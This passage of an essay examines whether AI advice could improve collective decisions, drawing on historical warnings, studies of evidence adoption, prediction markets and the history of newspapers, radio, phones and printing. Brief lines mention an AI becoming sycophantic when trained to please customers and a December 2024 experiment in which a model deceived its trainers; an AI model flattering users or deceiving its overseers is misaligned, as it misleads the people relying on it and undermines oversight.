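Supporters of the hope can reply that some AI tools benefit many people even if only one person chooses to use them. If the person who maintains a widely used program lets AI find and fix a security flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, even if they have never heard of the AI. This reply works well for software security and some other defences against misuse, but poorly for races, because rivals have to accept the same agreement.

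They can also reply that competence comes in degrees. Wentworth agrees that a client who knows a little more usually gets better results, except when a little knowledge makes the client overconfident. If the society in the first illustration made its own decisions correctly 80 percent of the time instead of half the time, its chance of getting all ten right at 30 percent uptake would rise from 1 percent to 19 percent. Partial competence would therefore help, but that is also a reason to improve human judgement directly. Wentworth draws this conclusion for his own field, advising people who hope to outsource alignment research to learn more about alignment themselves.

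The most important reply is that AI may reduce the skill needed to use it. An intent-aligned system could ask what the official is really worried about, explain why a request makes no sense and show how someone could check its answer. Better design can also prevent many mistakes. Wentworth describes an aeroplane whose flap and landing-gear levers were identical and side by side, so pilots kept retracting the gear as they landed. Putting a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever solved the problem. He doubts that better design is enough, because a designer has to know a subject well to know which mistakes to prevent.

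Experiments with current AI tools give mixed evidence. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave randomly selected Kenyan business owners an assistant based on GPT-4. The published version reports no significant effect on average. In the working paper, owners who were already doing well did just over 15 percent better with the assistant, while those who were doing badly did about 8 percent worse. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose different advice to follow and applied it differently. According to the review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), the stronger owners were more likely to act on advice specific to their business, and the weaker ones to follow generic recommendations.

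This is the circularity objection on a small scale. The owners who most needed help were the least able to tell which advice was worth taking. GPT-4 is far behind the models of late 2026, and a better adviser might give fewer generic recommendations. But the weaker owners ended up worse off even though some of the assistant's advice was good.

Other studies have found the opposite, including one in which inexperienced sales agents gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, think the difference lies in the "judgement burden", the expertise and effort needed to tell which AI output is usable. AI helps stronger users more when users have to make that judgement themselves, and weaker users more when someone else has already made it or the output is reliably good.

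They tested this in a first-year economics course at a British university. For one half of the course, AI produced podcasts, lists of common questions and study guides, which a named graduate assistant corrected before students saw them. The other half had nothing comparable, and the previous year's students had no such materials in either half. The change in marks from the previous year was about 2.3 marks out of 50 higher in the half with the materials than in the other half. About three-quarters of this gain came from the bottom fifth of the marks. Many employers require a grade of at least 60 percent, and the share of marks below that fell by 24.7 percentage points.

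The study has only 170 students, and it can't separate the effect of checking from the effect of having extra material. Students may also have moved revision time from one half of the course to the other. The study is therefore weak evidence that checking made the difference, though that explanation fits the Kenyan results well. If it is right, a society needs far fewer people who can judge AI's advice, as long as those few check it for everyone else. The society would still have to choose honest and capable checkers and believe them, which is a smaller version of the client's problem of choosing an expert.

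A more radical reply, made in an essay in Forethought's newsletter, is to hand decisions over to philosophically reflective AIs. The author expects these AIs to be wiser and more virtuous than people, and better at making hard decisions quickly. Nobody would then have to persuade a minister to act on each piece of advice. But people would still have to decide whether to hand over power, and to which AI, and they would have to get this right with the competence they have now. That decision would also be harder to reverse than almost any other.

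### A rising bar

Critics can accept some of these replies and still argue that AI raises the level of competence a society needs. It forces people to make new decisions, such as what rights to give AI systems or whether to let drones police a city. Suppose that, in the first illustration, AI doubles the number of decisions that must all go right, from ten to twenty. At 90 percent uptake, the chance of success is then 14 percent, still well above the 0.1 percent the society had with ten decisions and no AI. At 30 percent uptake, the chance is about 0.01 percent, which is worse than without AI. The society needs an uptake of about 46 percent to do as well as it would have without AI.

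Relying on AI may also make people worse at using it. Carlsmith worries that handing over safety work could reduce people's understanding and control, even if the AIs behave as intended. Like Wentworth's client, people who no longer understand a subject may not notice when the advice stops being good. Some might trust all the advice, and high uptake would not reveal that they were doing so. Others might stop listening after the first serious failure. In the second illustration with *k* = 1, if more than 25 percent of uptake lapsed each period, no level of uptake could last.

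High uptake can also leave a society divided. A commenter on *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* imagined a few factions, each internally peaceful, well coordinated and mostly clear-headed, but wrong about something crucial and in bitter conflict with one another. The factions might each take excellent advice on their own affairs and still fail at the decisions they had to make together.

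How much the required competence rises depends on how many mistakes a society can survive. Another commenter on the same essay feared that safety might require so much coordination that individuals would essentially become drones. Someone replied that this was possible but unlikely, because a society doesn't have to rule out a massive number of things unless the world is extremely vulnerable. If most of the new decisions can be corrected later, doubling their number does much less damage than the calculation with twenty suggests.

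Even if the level of competence required rises a lot, refusing AI's advice would not lower it. Companies and rival governments will keep deploying AI, so a government that refuses the advice will still face most of the new decisions.

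## Do leaders act on good warnings and advice?

How leaders have responded to expert warnings and advice in the past gives some idea of how they would respond to advice from AI. AI differs from human advisers in important ways, but the people it would advise are much the same.

### Four warnings that failed

Germany spent about a year massing troops near the Soviet border before it invaded in June 1941. By one count, which Steury (2006) cites in *What Stalin Knew*, Stalin received 87 separate, credible warnings. He dismissed them because he was sure Hitler would finish the war with Britain first. German deception encouraged this belief. It apparently included two letters in which Hitler told Stalin the troops were in the east to keep them safe from British bombers. More warnings did not help because Stalin suspected a plot to deceive him about German intentions. He had no particular reason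 to trust Churchill or Roosevelt, so he saw their warnings as part of the plot.

Stalin's subordinates also had good reason to tell him what he wanted to hear. Ivan Proskurov, who ran military intelligence until 1940, insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and the regime shot him in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin, and prospered. In May 1941 Golikov knew that Germany had increased its divisions near the border from 70 to 107, but still forecast that it would attack British positions next.

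In October 1973 Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel, starting the Yom Kippur War. According to Brookings' *The fog of certainty*, Israeli intelligence had enough evidence to see the attack coming but relied on an assumption, later called "the concept", that Arab states would not start a war they could not win. Brookings' *Enigma* describes a secret visit to Israel on 25 September, during which King Hussein of Jordan warned Prime Minister Golda Meir. Military intelligence still rated war a "low probability".

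Its head, Eli Zeira, could have checked by activating Israel's secret listening devices. *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* (Israel Hayom) reports that from June 1973 Israel used the devices only intermittently, for fear of discovery, and that only Zeira could order their activation. He left them off while his superiors believed they were on, so the lack of alarming news from the devices was falsely reassuring. The Wilson Quarterly (2014), summarising work by the historian Uri Bar-Joseph, suggests that Zeira disliked ambiguity and was very confident of Israel's military superiority, but treats his behaviour as partly unexplained. He had also been right a few months earlier, when Israel prepared for a war that he doubted would come.

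Zeira may have received too much of the blame. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* argues that the official inquiry concentrated on intelligence officers and went easy on Meir because one of its members wanted to join her cabinet.

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States correctly predicted the attack and published much of what it knew. French and German intelligence agencies remained doubtful. French analysts saw the same troops but thought that conquering Ukraine would cost Russia too much. They were right about the cost, but Putin invaded anyway. America's false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 had also made its allies warier of its intelligence. President Zelensky, who played the danger down, later told the *Washington Post* that warning Ukrainians openly would have cost the economy $7 billion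 a month. The warnings were still useful, since Ukraine moved aircraft and air defences shortly before the attack.

Before 2020, most health officials believed that a pandemic was likely sooner or later. A British government exercise in 2016 concluded that the country was not ready for a severe one, but by mid-2020 the government had carried out fewer than half of the exercise's 22 recommendations. The United States handed out tens of millions of masks from its stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and never properly replaced them. Politicians get little credit for preparing. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though, by its estimate, a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

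### Warnings that leaders heeded

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit these gases in 1987, before scientists had firmly established that the gases caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. The treaty took thirteen years even though two things helped it. Producers resisted at first, but DuPont, the largest, supported international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

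The response to Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines took about ten weeks. After steam explosions in April 1991, Philippine and American volcanologists installed instruments, set up a simple five-level alert system, and showed officials and residents a video of what eruptions do to nearby towns. The authorities moved tens of thousands of people away before the main eruption on 15 June, and the US Geological Survey estimates that this saved at least 5,000 lives. People could see and feel the volcano's activity, the experts were there in person, and anyone who left could go home if nothing happened.

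Leaders also sometimes act on warnings that turn out to be false. In February 1976 a recruit at Fort Dix, an American army base, died of a flu virus that experts thought resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. No pandemic came, but more than 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the campaign in December. They stopped it because the vaccine was causing roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing illness, for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

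Ford's decision may still have been reasonable. On a simple account, a precaution is worth taking when

*p* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the warning is true, *L* is the loss the precaution would prevent and *C* is its cost. According to Neustadt and Fineberg's official review, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic ranged from 2 to 20 percent. The programme cost about $135 million, so even at 2 percent it was worth paying for if it would prevent losses of more than $6.75 billion, and a repeat of 1918 would have been far worse than that. Including the vaccine's side effects would raise the bar somewhat.

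But nobody asked the experts for their numbers. Officials also treated making the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision, when they could have stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread.

### Theories of why warnings fail

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic account of a missed warning. She distinguished signals, which are clues to a particular danger, from noise, the irrelevant or contradictory information around them. The United States had plenty of signals of a Japanese attack in 1941, but they were easy to pick out from the noise only afterwards. Hindsight also complicates the Soviet case. Steury cautions that some of what now looks like a warning, such as German troop movements in July 1940, may have had nothing to do with an invasion.

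Better analysis would solve only part of the problem, because noise is not the only cause of failure. Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* (1978) that the worst mistakes usually come from the leaders who receive intelligence, rather than the people who collect or analyse it. Leaders are busy and interpret reports in the light of policies they already have. Betts thought organisational reforms would bring only modest gains, because each has drawbacks. For example, leaders learn to ignore analysts who always report the worst case, and appointing an official devil's advocate soon becomes a formality.

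*Warning about War* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) treats a warning as an attempt to persuade, so its success depends on who gives it, how they put it and what the listener already believes, as well as on whether it is accurate. Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) compares failures such as Pearl Harbor with successes such as the Battle of Midway six months later. It concludes that leaders rarely act on broad strategic warnings, but do act when they get specific intelligence about an attack and are already inclined to listen.

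Dahl's comparison addresses a serious weakness in this literature. People remember ignored warnings that came true and forget the many that did not. Warnings that worked are also easy to miss, because a prevented disaster can look like a false alarm. A list of famous failures therefore can't show how often leaders neglect good advice.

False alarms would be a problem even for a very good AI. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an AI assesses 100 borders every month for signs of a surprise attack, and one attack happens each year. The AI catches 95 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the other assessments. It would raise about twelve false alarms a year and about one true one, so each alarm would have about a 7 percent chance of being true, and a president who ignored them all would be right about 13 times out of 14. By the formula above, a 7 percent chance would justify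 moving some aircraft but perhaps not evacuating a capital. If the AI cut its false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent, more than four in ten alarms would be true.

### How often officials use evidence

Field studies can avoid this selection problem by choosing the advice first and then recording what officials do with it. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments with local leaders in Brazil. In one, 764 officials, mostly mayors, guessed how much an early-childhood programme would raise test scores. They could then learn what a real study had found by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. After seeing a result, they moved their guesses roughly a third of the way towards it, although about a quarter did not change their guesses at all. They were no more likely to resist findings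 that contradicted their beliefs than findings that supported them.

The other experiment measured whether policy changed. The researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. They surveyed the towns 15 to 24 months later and found that attending had raised the chance that a town used reminders by about 10 percentage points. In the control group, 32 percent of towns used them. The true effect of attending could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points.

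Only 38 percent of the invited mayors attended, so an invitation changed policy in about 4 of every 100 towns. The policy was cheap and uncontroversial and would bring in money, and the mayors knew the organisation presenting it. The result shows that missing information is sometimes the obstacle, but it gives little reason to expect leaders to act on advice that is unwelcome or expensive to follow.

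*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) examined whether 30 American cities adopted changes they had tested themselves. The cities had run 73 randomised trials of small changes to letters and emails, for example to get people to pay fines on time. City staff had helped design the changes, and the legal and political obstacles had already been cleared. The cities later adopted the tested change in only 27 percent of cases.

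The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30 percent of the changes with a statistically significant benefit and 25 percent of those that seemed to do harm. Whether the city had already been sending the letter mattered most. Cities adopted new wording for existing letters in 67 percent of trials (14 of 21), but adopted newly created letters in 12 percent (6 of 52). Researchers and trial staff had expected a gap of only 11 percentage points.

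DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to inertia, since letters a city already sends will go out anyway, while a new letter needs someone to send it. City employees, asked what would help, ranked attention from their leaders above money, staff and training, and put stronger evidence near the bottom. The cities got only about a third of the benefit they would have had from adopting every change that worked.

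### Accurate forecasts that few people used

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share that would pay $1 costs 60 cents, the price implies a probability of about 60 percent. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* recounts that in 2007 a group of scholars, including the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Daniel Kahneman, argued that such markets could greatly improve public and private decisions.

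US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network from 2010 to 2020. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts on it, but one insider estimated that analysts cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports. No agency wanted to run it permanently. The National Intelligence Council took it on, then handed it back to the research agency that had helped create it, which did not consider running it part of its job.

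Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about what had gone wrong. Sixty percent mentioned bureaucratic politics, such as analysts having no career incentive to cite a crowd that might outperform them. Fifty-six percent said decision-makers had little interest in probabilities, and 48 percent said people did not know how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8 percent said the forecasts were hard to use or lacked transparency. All the interviewees already knew about these forecasting projects, so they may have viewed them more favourably than their colleagues did.

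Some of the neglect may have been reasonable. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the market with 99 forecasts taken from 41 intelligence reports and found the market more accurate. But the reports described probabilities in words, which five other analysts had to convert into numbers, so some of the apparent error could have come from their conversions. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputes the finding.

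Companies have had similar experiences. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) found that a market at Ford predicted weekly car sales with a squared error 25 percent lower than that of the company's experts, though the difference could be due to chance. At Google, a senior executive told staff that their market had correctly predicted the company's repeated failure to fill an important post. Managers then changed their plans and filled it that quarter. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz also knew of four companies where senior managers had an internal market shut down or limited after it forecast problems with a project, and one of those projects became a well-known debacle.

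Google later started a second market, which collected over 175,000 predictions in about a year. Employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten for *Mantic Monday* had seen no sign that executives took much notice of it. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, said of the first market that the company most wanted forecasts about secret matters such as acquisitions, but that anyone who saw the market's prices would then have inside information.

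### What AI advice could change

AI could solve Varian's problem because it can make a forecast for one executive without hundreds of employees seeing the question. This might also help with managers who dislike how a market spreads bad news. But a private warning is easier to bury than a public one, since nobody else may know the executive received it.

AI should help most with noise, cost and delay. It can read far more reports than any team of analysts, and could point out that a forecast like Golikov's does not fit the troop numbers. It could do some of the monitoring in places that can't afford a volcanologist, or draft a city's new letter and schedule it to go out every month. But deceivers can use AI too, so it may also add to the noise.

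AI also has the advantage of being able to build a track record by answering thousands of questions whose answers soon become known, which no minister's adviser has time to do. However, the intelligence market also had a track record, and many people who could have used the market did not know how good its record was. AI can explain its reasoning, while a market provides only a price, but if the interviewees were right that transparency mattered little, good explanations may increase the use of its advice less than one would expect.

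Conflicting interests and political risks are much harder to remove. A better forecast would have made Zelensky more certain of the invasion, but announcing it would have been just as damaging. AI might find ways to reduce some of the drawbacks of acting, as substitutes did when chlorofluorocarbons were phased out, but someone would still have to be willing to accept the rest.

Some leaders would also rather not know, or would not change course if they did. In 1942 Hitler admitted to Marshal Mannerheim, the Finnish military leader, that he had badly underestimated the number of Soviet tanks. He said that knowing the true number would have made the decision harder, but that he would have invaded anyway.

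An AI has no career to protect and no fear of being shot, which should make it more honest than Golikov. But customers can switch to a more agreeable product, and developers can train an AI to please customers. This would make the AI sycophantic, meaning it would tend to tell users what they want to hear. Intent alignment may not prevent this if the operator really wants reassurance.

### Warnings about AI itself

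Governments are now receiving warnings about AI, and many of the same obstacles have appeared. In January 2025, an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the *International AI Safety Report*, in time for a summit in Paris the next month. At the summit, US Vice President JD Vance told other leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

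By mid-2026 about 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023 but still only about 7 percent of members. Officials have responded most to dangers they can already see. Anthropic's Mythos models made cyberattacks a pressing concern, but a French advocate who briefs ministerial offices found that officials' interest usually didn't extend to other risks, and that they still asked whether it was all hype.

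Their suspicion is understandable. AI companies know the most about their models, but they also benefit when people believe the models are powerful. Stalin had a similar reason to discount Churchill's warnings, since Britain would benefit if the Soviet Union entered the war. The evidence can also be ambiguous. Some safety researchers had expected that seeing an AI deceive its trainers would settle the argument. But when Anthropic published an experiment in December 2024 in which a model did this, experts disagreed about what it meant.

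Some people soften the warnings they give. About ten civil-society organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, named no specific risk in their joint submission to an international consultation. They feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole document. This tactic was defensible and far from Golikov's dishonesty, but readers of the submission did not learn what the organisations were most worried about.

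Officials may be slow to act even when they accept a warning. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan endorsed the screening of synthetic DNA orders. A year later, screening was still not mandatory.

California acted faster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. They published their report in June 2025, and that September he signed a different bill that drew on it. The new law requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It was also much easier for the industry to accept than the vetoed bill, which would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue those that didn't.

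## Did earlier information technologies improve collective decisions?

Leaders often ignore good advice, but information can change their decisions by reaching other people. A minister who ignores a report of a coming famine may act once voters read about it in the newspaper. Printing, newspapers, radio, telephones and the internet all spread information much more widely, so their history gives some idea of what AI could do for a whole society.

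### Informed people and good decisions

A technology improves collective decisions if it leads groups to better-informed choices, makes governments more responsive to people's needs, or prevents disasters. People can learn a lot without any of this happening. For example, voters may find out that their government is corrupt but have nobody better to vote for.

A group can make worse decisions even when each member becomes better informed. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each independently has a 55 percent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 84 percent of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out (a result that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785). Suppose a new medium then raises each person's chance to 60 percent, but they all get their answer from the same source. When the source is wrong, everyone is wrong, so the majority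 is right only 60 percent of the time.

Studies of what individuals know can't show whether a technology improved collective decisions. The most useful studies look at what governments or markets did differently.

### Newspapers, radio and relief spending

After 1880, British India's famine codes told local officials to watch for signs such as falling harvests and rising food prices, and to respond with food and public works. Major famines still followed in 1896, 1899 and 1943. Since independence in 1947, India has had elected governments, a largely free press and no major famine. China had neither an elected government nor a free press, and its famine of 1958 to 1961 killed an estimated 16.5 to 29.5 million people. The economist Amartya Sen attributed much of this difference to elections and newspapers, but India and China differed in many other ways.

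Besley and Burgess, in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, tested Sen's idea by comparing India's 16 major states from 1958 to 1992. They measured how much food and disaster relief each state government provided after a poor harvest or a flood, controlling for fixed differences between states and changes that affected the whole country. When food production fell by 10 percent, a state with typical newspaper circulation distributed 1 percent more food, while a state at the 75th percentile of circulation distributed 2.28 percent more.

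Only newspapers in local languages made a difference to relief spending, while those in English and Hindi, which were less likely to cover local events, had no detectable effect. It is hard to think of a hidden cause, such as better government, that would raise both relief spending and the circulation of Tamil newspapers but not English ones. State income didn't seem to affect relief spending either. The study does not show how well governments spent the extra money.

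Besley and Burgess explain the result with a model of a politician who only cares about staying in office. The politician chooses the amount of effort *e* that maximises

*P*(*e*, *m*) × Ω − *e*,

where *P* is the chance of re-election, *m* is how active the media are and Ω is the value of holding office. More active media make *P* rise faster with effort, because more voters hear about what the politician did, so effort pays better. But if voters can't remove the politician, *P* doesn't depend on effort at all, and the best choice is to do nothing however good the newspapers are. This may be why the famine codes achieved so little under colonial rule. Officials had good instructions, but the people who were starving could not vote them out.

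Radio had a similar effect in the United States. *Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending* (Strömberg, 1999) studies a relief programme that spent $3.6 billion between 1933 and 1935. State governors divided the money among counties. At the time, 63 percent of households in New Jersey owned a radio, compared with 5 percent in Mississippi. Across about 3,000 counties, relief spending was 11 percent higher for each standard deviation increase in radio ownership, after controlling for income, unemployment and other differences. Spending was about 2 percent lower for each additional percentage point of illiteracy.

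Radio owners benefited more than other people. In Strömberg's model, each governor has a fixed budget, so extra money for one county comes out of another's share. Governors became more responsive to informed voters, who were not necessarily the people who most needed help. If AI helps some groups much more than others to follow politics and press their claims, it could shift public money in the same way.

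The effect of radio also depended on who controlled it. According to *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with radio reception while the democratic government broadcast its own political news. After Hitler became chancellor in 1933, the Nazis took over the broadcasts, and the effect reversed during the last competitive election campaign. Once the Nazis had established their rule, their broadcasts incited people to denounce Jews to the authorities.

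### Phones, telegrams and the value of speed

Mobile phones produced one of the quickest recorded improvements, in the fish markets of Kerala in southern India. Before they had phones, fishers at sea didn't know the prices on shore and nearly always sold at their home beach. One morning in January 1997, 11 boats at Badagara found no buyers and dumped their fish, while 27 buyers at two beaches within 15 kilometres were about to leave without any fish.

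Phone service reached three parts of the coast at different times between 1997 and 2000. Jensen (2007), in *The Digital Provide*, surveyed 300 fishing units in 15 markets every week and compared areas that had just gained service with those still waiting. Before phones, 5 to 8 percent of boats failed to sell their catch on an average day, but afterwards almost all of them sold it. Within weeks, the standard deviation of prices across beaches fell from 60–70 percent of the average price to 15 percent or less. Fishers' profits rose by 8 percent and the price to consumers fell by 4 percent.

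Phones worked this well partly because fishers' societies had already changed the market. Srinivasan and Burrell returned to the area in 2012 and carried out 80 interviews for *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists* (2015). They did not dispute Jensen's main finding, but they learned that middlemen had once lent fishers money for boats and then bought the catch at whatever price they liked. From the 1980s, the societies offered fishers other loans and hired auctioneers to get a better price. A fisher who still owed his catch to a moneylender would have gained little from knowing the price at the next beach.

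The fish market could improve without fishers agreeing on anything, because each captain could respond to prices by himself. Overfishing is different because a phone helps a captain sell more of his catch but gives him no reason to catch less. Kerala's fishers used unions and protests to press for limits on trawling.

Much earlier, the telegraph had helped merchants without doing the same for governments. Claudia Steinwender (2018) found that the transatlantic cable of 1866 brought cotton prices in New York and Liverpool closer together. In diplomacy, slow messages had certainly led to deaths. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Ghent. The telegraph shortened such delays, and Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia by telegram in July 1914. But David Nickles argues in *Under the Wire* (2003)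 that telegrams also made crises harder to manage, because they left diplomats less time to think and let public anger build faster.

### Mobile internet and social media

Mobile internet made people better informed about their governments and, on average, lowered their confidence in them. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019) combined surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries with maps of where 3G networks arrived between 2008 and 2017. In a typical region, 39 percent of people gained access over that decade, which lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent. To check that the networks were the cause, they used the fact that frequent lightning slows the spread of networks by making them expensive to maintain. They got similar results.

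Much of this loss of confidence seems to have been justified. It occurred only where governments did not censor the internet, and real corruption scandals damaged a government's reputation more in places with 3G. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, approval rose.

It is less clear that voters then made better choices. In 102 European elections, the spread of 3G reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points in an average region. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Guriev and colleagues could not explain why only populists benefited, and they did not measure whether the new governments were less corrupt. Mobile internet clearly helped people see a problem, but there is no comparable evidence that it helped them agree on how to fix it.

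Experiments on social media show how hard it is to infer effects on societies from effects on individuals. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid randomly chosen Americans to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left were happier and less politically polarised, but they also knew less about the news. In a much larger experiment, *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues had some of about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users stay away for six weeks before the election. This had little or no effect on their political views, dislike of the other party or beliefs about election fraud.

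These experiments can't measure what would happen if Facebook didn't exist. A person who leaves for six weeks still lives among people who use it, votes for candidates who campaign on it and reads journalists who follow it. Facebook could have changed all of these people without the experiments detecting it.

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) covers 496 articles, only 24 of which could support conclusions about cause and effect. Digital media generally increased political participation and knowledge, but also increased polarisation and lowered trust in institutions. The benefits appeared mostly in emerging democracies, and the harms mostly in Europe and the United States. *A Comment on "A Systematic Review of Worldwide Causal and Correlational Evidence"* (Xia, Ye and Debnath, 2025) adds 110 newer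 papers and reaches the same conclusions.

The review counts falling trust as bad for established democracies, which is reasonable only if their institutions deserve more trust than they get. It also deliberately excludes institutions and policy results. So after hundreds of studies, researchers know a fair amount about how digital media affect citizens but much less about whether countries that use them govern themselves better.

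### Printing, science and witch-hunting

Johannes Gutenberg was printing books in Mainz by the 1450s. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that printing helped make modern science possible. Scribes introduced new errors whenever they copied a table of planetary positions, but a printer could produce hundreds of nearly identical copies. Astronomers in different countries could then compare the same figures with the sky. In 1563 the 16-year-old Tycho Brahe watched Jupiter pass Saturn and found that one set of printed tables had the date wrong by about a month and another by several days. He spent much of his life collecting better observations.

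Adrian Johns disagreed in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). He pointed out that early printed books were often pirated and full of mistakes, and that readers had no particular reason to believe them. In his account, printers, booksellers and scholars had to work for a long time to make print trustworthy. The Royal Society of London, founded in 1660, helped by having its members witness experiments and by keeping a register of discoveries. Its journal started in 1665, about two centuries after Gutenberg.

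Printing also helped spread witch-hunting. In 1485 the bishop responsible for Innsbruck stopped a witch trial led by Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican inquisitor, and told him to leave. Kramer then wrote the *Malleus Maleficarum*, or *Hammer of Witches*, a manual on how to identify, interrogate and convict witches. The bishop could not stop the book, which appeared in 1486 and went through about thirty editions in less than two centuries. Kramer made it look more authoritative by including a letter from the pope and an endorsement from theologians in Cologne, part of which he may have forged.

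Kerice Doten-Snitker, Steven Pfaff and Yuan Hsiao (2024) compared the publication of the *Malleus* with the dates of witch trials in 553 central European cities. They found that trials became more likely after new editions appeared nearby, and that cities also copied their neighbours. Historians estimate that European courts executed 40,000 to 60,000 people for witchcraft, mostly long after Kramer's death.

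Astronomy and witch-hunting differed in how people checked what they read. Brahe could compare a table with the sky, and the table had no effect on what he saw there. An interrogator who followed the *Malleus* tortured suspects until they confessed to what the book described, so their confessions seemed to confirm it. More books could not fix this, though some helped. Friedrich Spee, a Jesuit who had heard the confessions of condemned women, argued in a 1631 book that torture could make anyone confess. Courts that reviewed the evidence could do more. The Parlement of Paris, an appeal court for much of France, upheld only about a quarter of the death sentences for witchcraft that it reviewed.

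### Cyclone warnings in Bangladesh

In November 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Weather satellites had detected it, and radio stations had broadcast warnings. *The Deadliest Tropical Cyclone in History?* (Frank and Husain, 1971) reported that about 90 percent of people in the area knew of the storm but only about 1 percent took refuge in a strong building. If the other 10 percent had also known and had responded in the same way, the share taking refuge would have risen only to about 1.1 percent. Most people had no strong building within reach, and many did not realise how high the water would come.

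The government and the Red Crescent set up the Cyclone Preparedness Programme in the early 1970s. It trains local volunteers to receive forecasts by radio and warn their neighbours with flags, sirens and megaphones, going door to door if necessary. Building enough shelters took much longer. When another severe cyclone struck in April 1991, about 138,000 people died. Caryn Bern and colleagues surveyed 1,123 people in the affected area and found that nearly 22 percent of those who did not reach a brick or concrete building had died, while everyone who reached one survived.

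When Cyclone Sidr hit Bangladesh in November 2007, the country had more than 2,000 shelters and over 40,000 volunteers. About three million people left their homes, and around 3,400 died. Six months later, Cyclone Nargis hit Myanmar. India's weather service had warned Myanmar about two days ahead, but the country had few shelters and nothing like Bangladesh's network of volunteers. About 138,000 people died or went missing.

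Some of the improvement was luck, because Sidr came ashore near a large mangrove forest and at low tide, which reduced the flooding. The country had also built embankments and become richer. The warning system therefore doesn't account for the whole fall in deaths, but the 1991 survey leaves little doubt that shelters saved lives.

Even with forecasts and shelters, some people ignored accurate warnings, and planners had to learn why before the warnings could help them. Some stayed at home because they feared thieves or would not abandon their cattle, and some women avoided crowded shelters that had no separate space for them. Later shelters often had room for animals and separate rooms for women.

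### What had to exist first

| Technology | Main gain | What it depended on | Rough time to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones in Kerala | Less wasted fish | Independent credit, auctioneers, nearby markets | Weeks |
| Radio in the US | More relief for listeners' counties | Elections, a relief budget | 10 to 15 years from the first regular broadcasts |
| Cyclone forecasts in Bangladesh | Far fewer deaths | Shelters, volunteers, embankments | About 35 years |
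| Newspapers in India | More relief after bad harvests | Elections, a free local press, a relief system | Several decades from the famine codes |
| Printing | Science that readers could check and correct | Learned societies, journals, shared methods | About 200 years |

These times are rough because each starts from a different kind of event, and five well-known cases are not a fair sample. Even so, the quickest gain came where each person could act alone and see the result the same day. Gains took much longer where people first had to build something, change who held power or learn whom to believe.

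This partly supports the circularity objection, since information did little for societies that lacked the means to use it. But most of these societies did not start with what they needed. Bangladesh was one of the poorest countries in the world when it began training volunteers. The technology also helped people build the institutions it depended on. The Royal Society, for example, used print to publish and criticise experiments. Societies could start with modest competence and add to it, though hundreds of thousands of people died while they did.

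### How far AI is different

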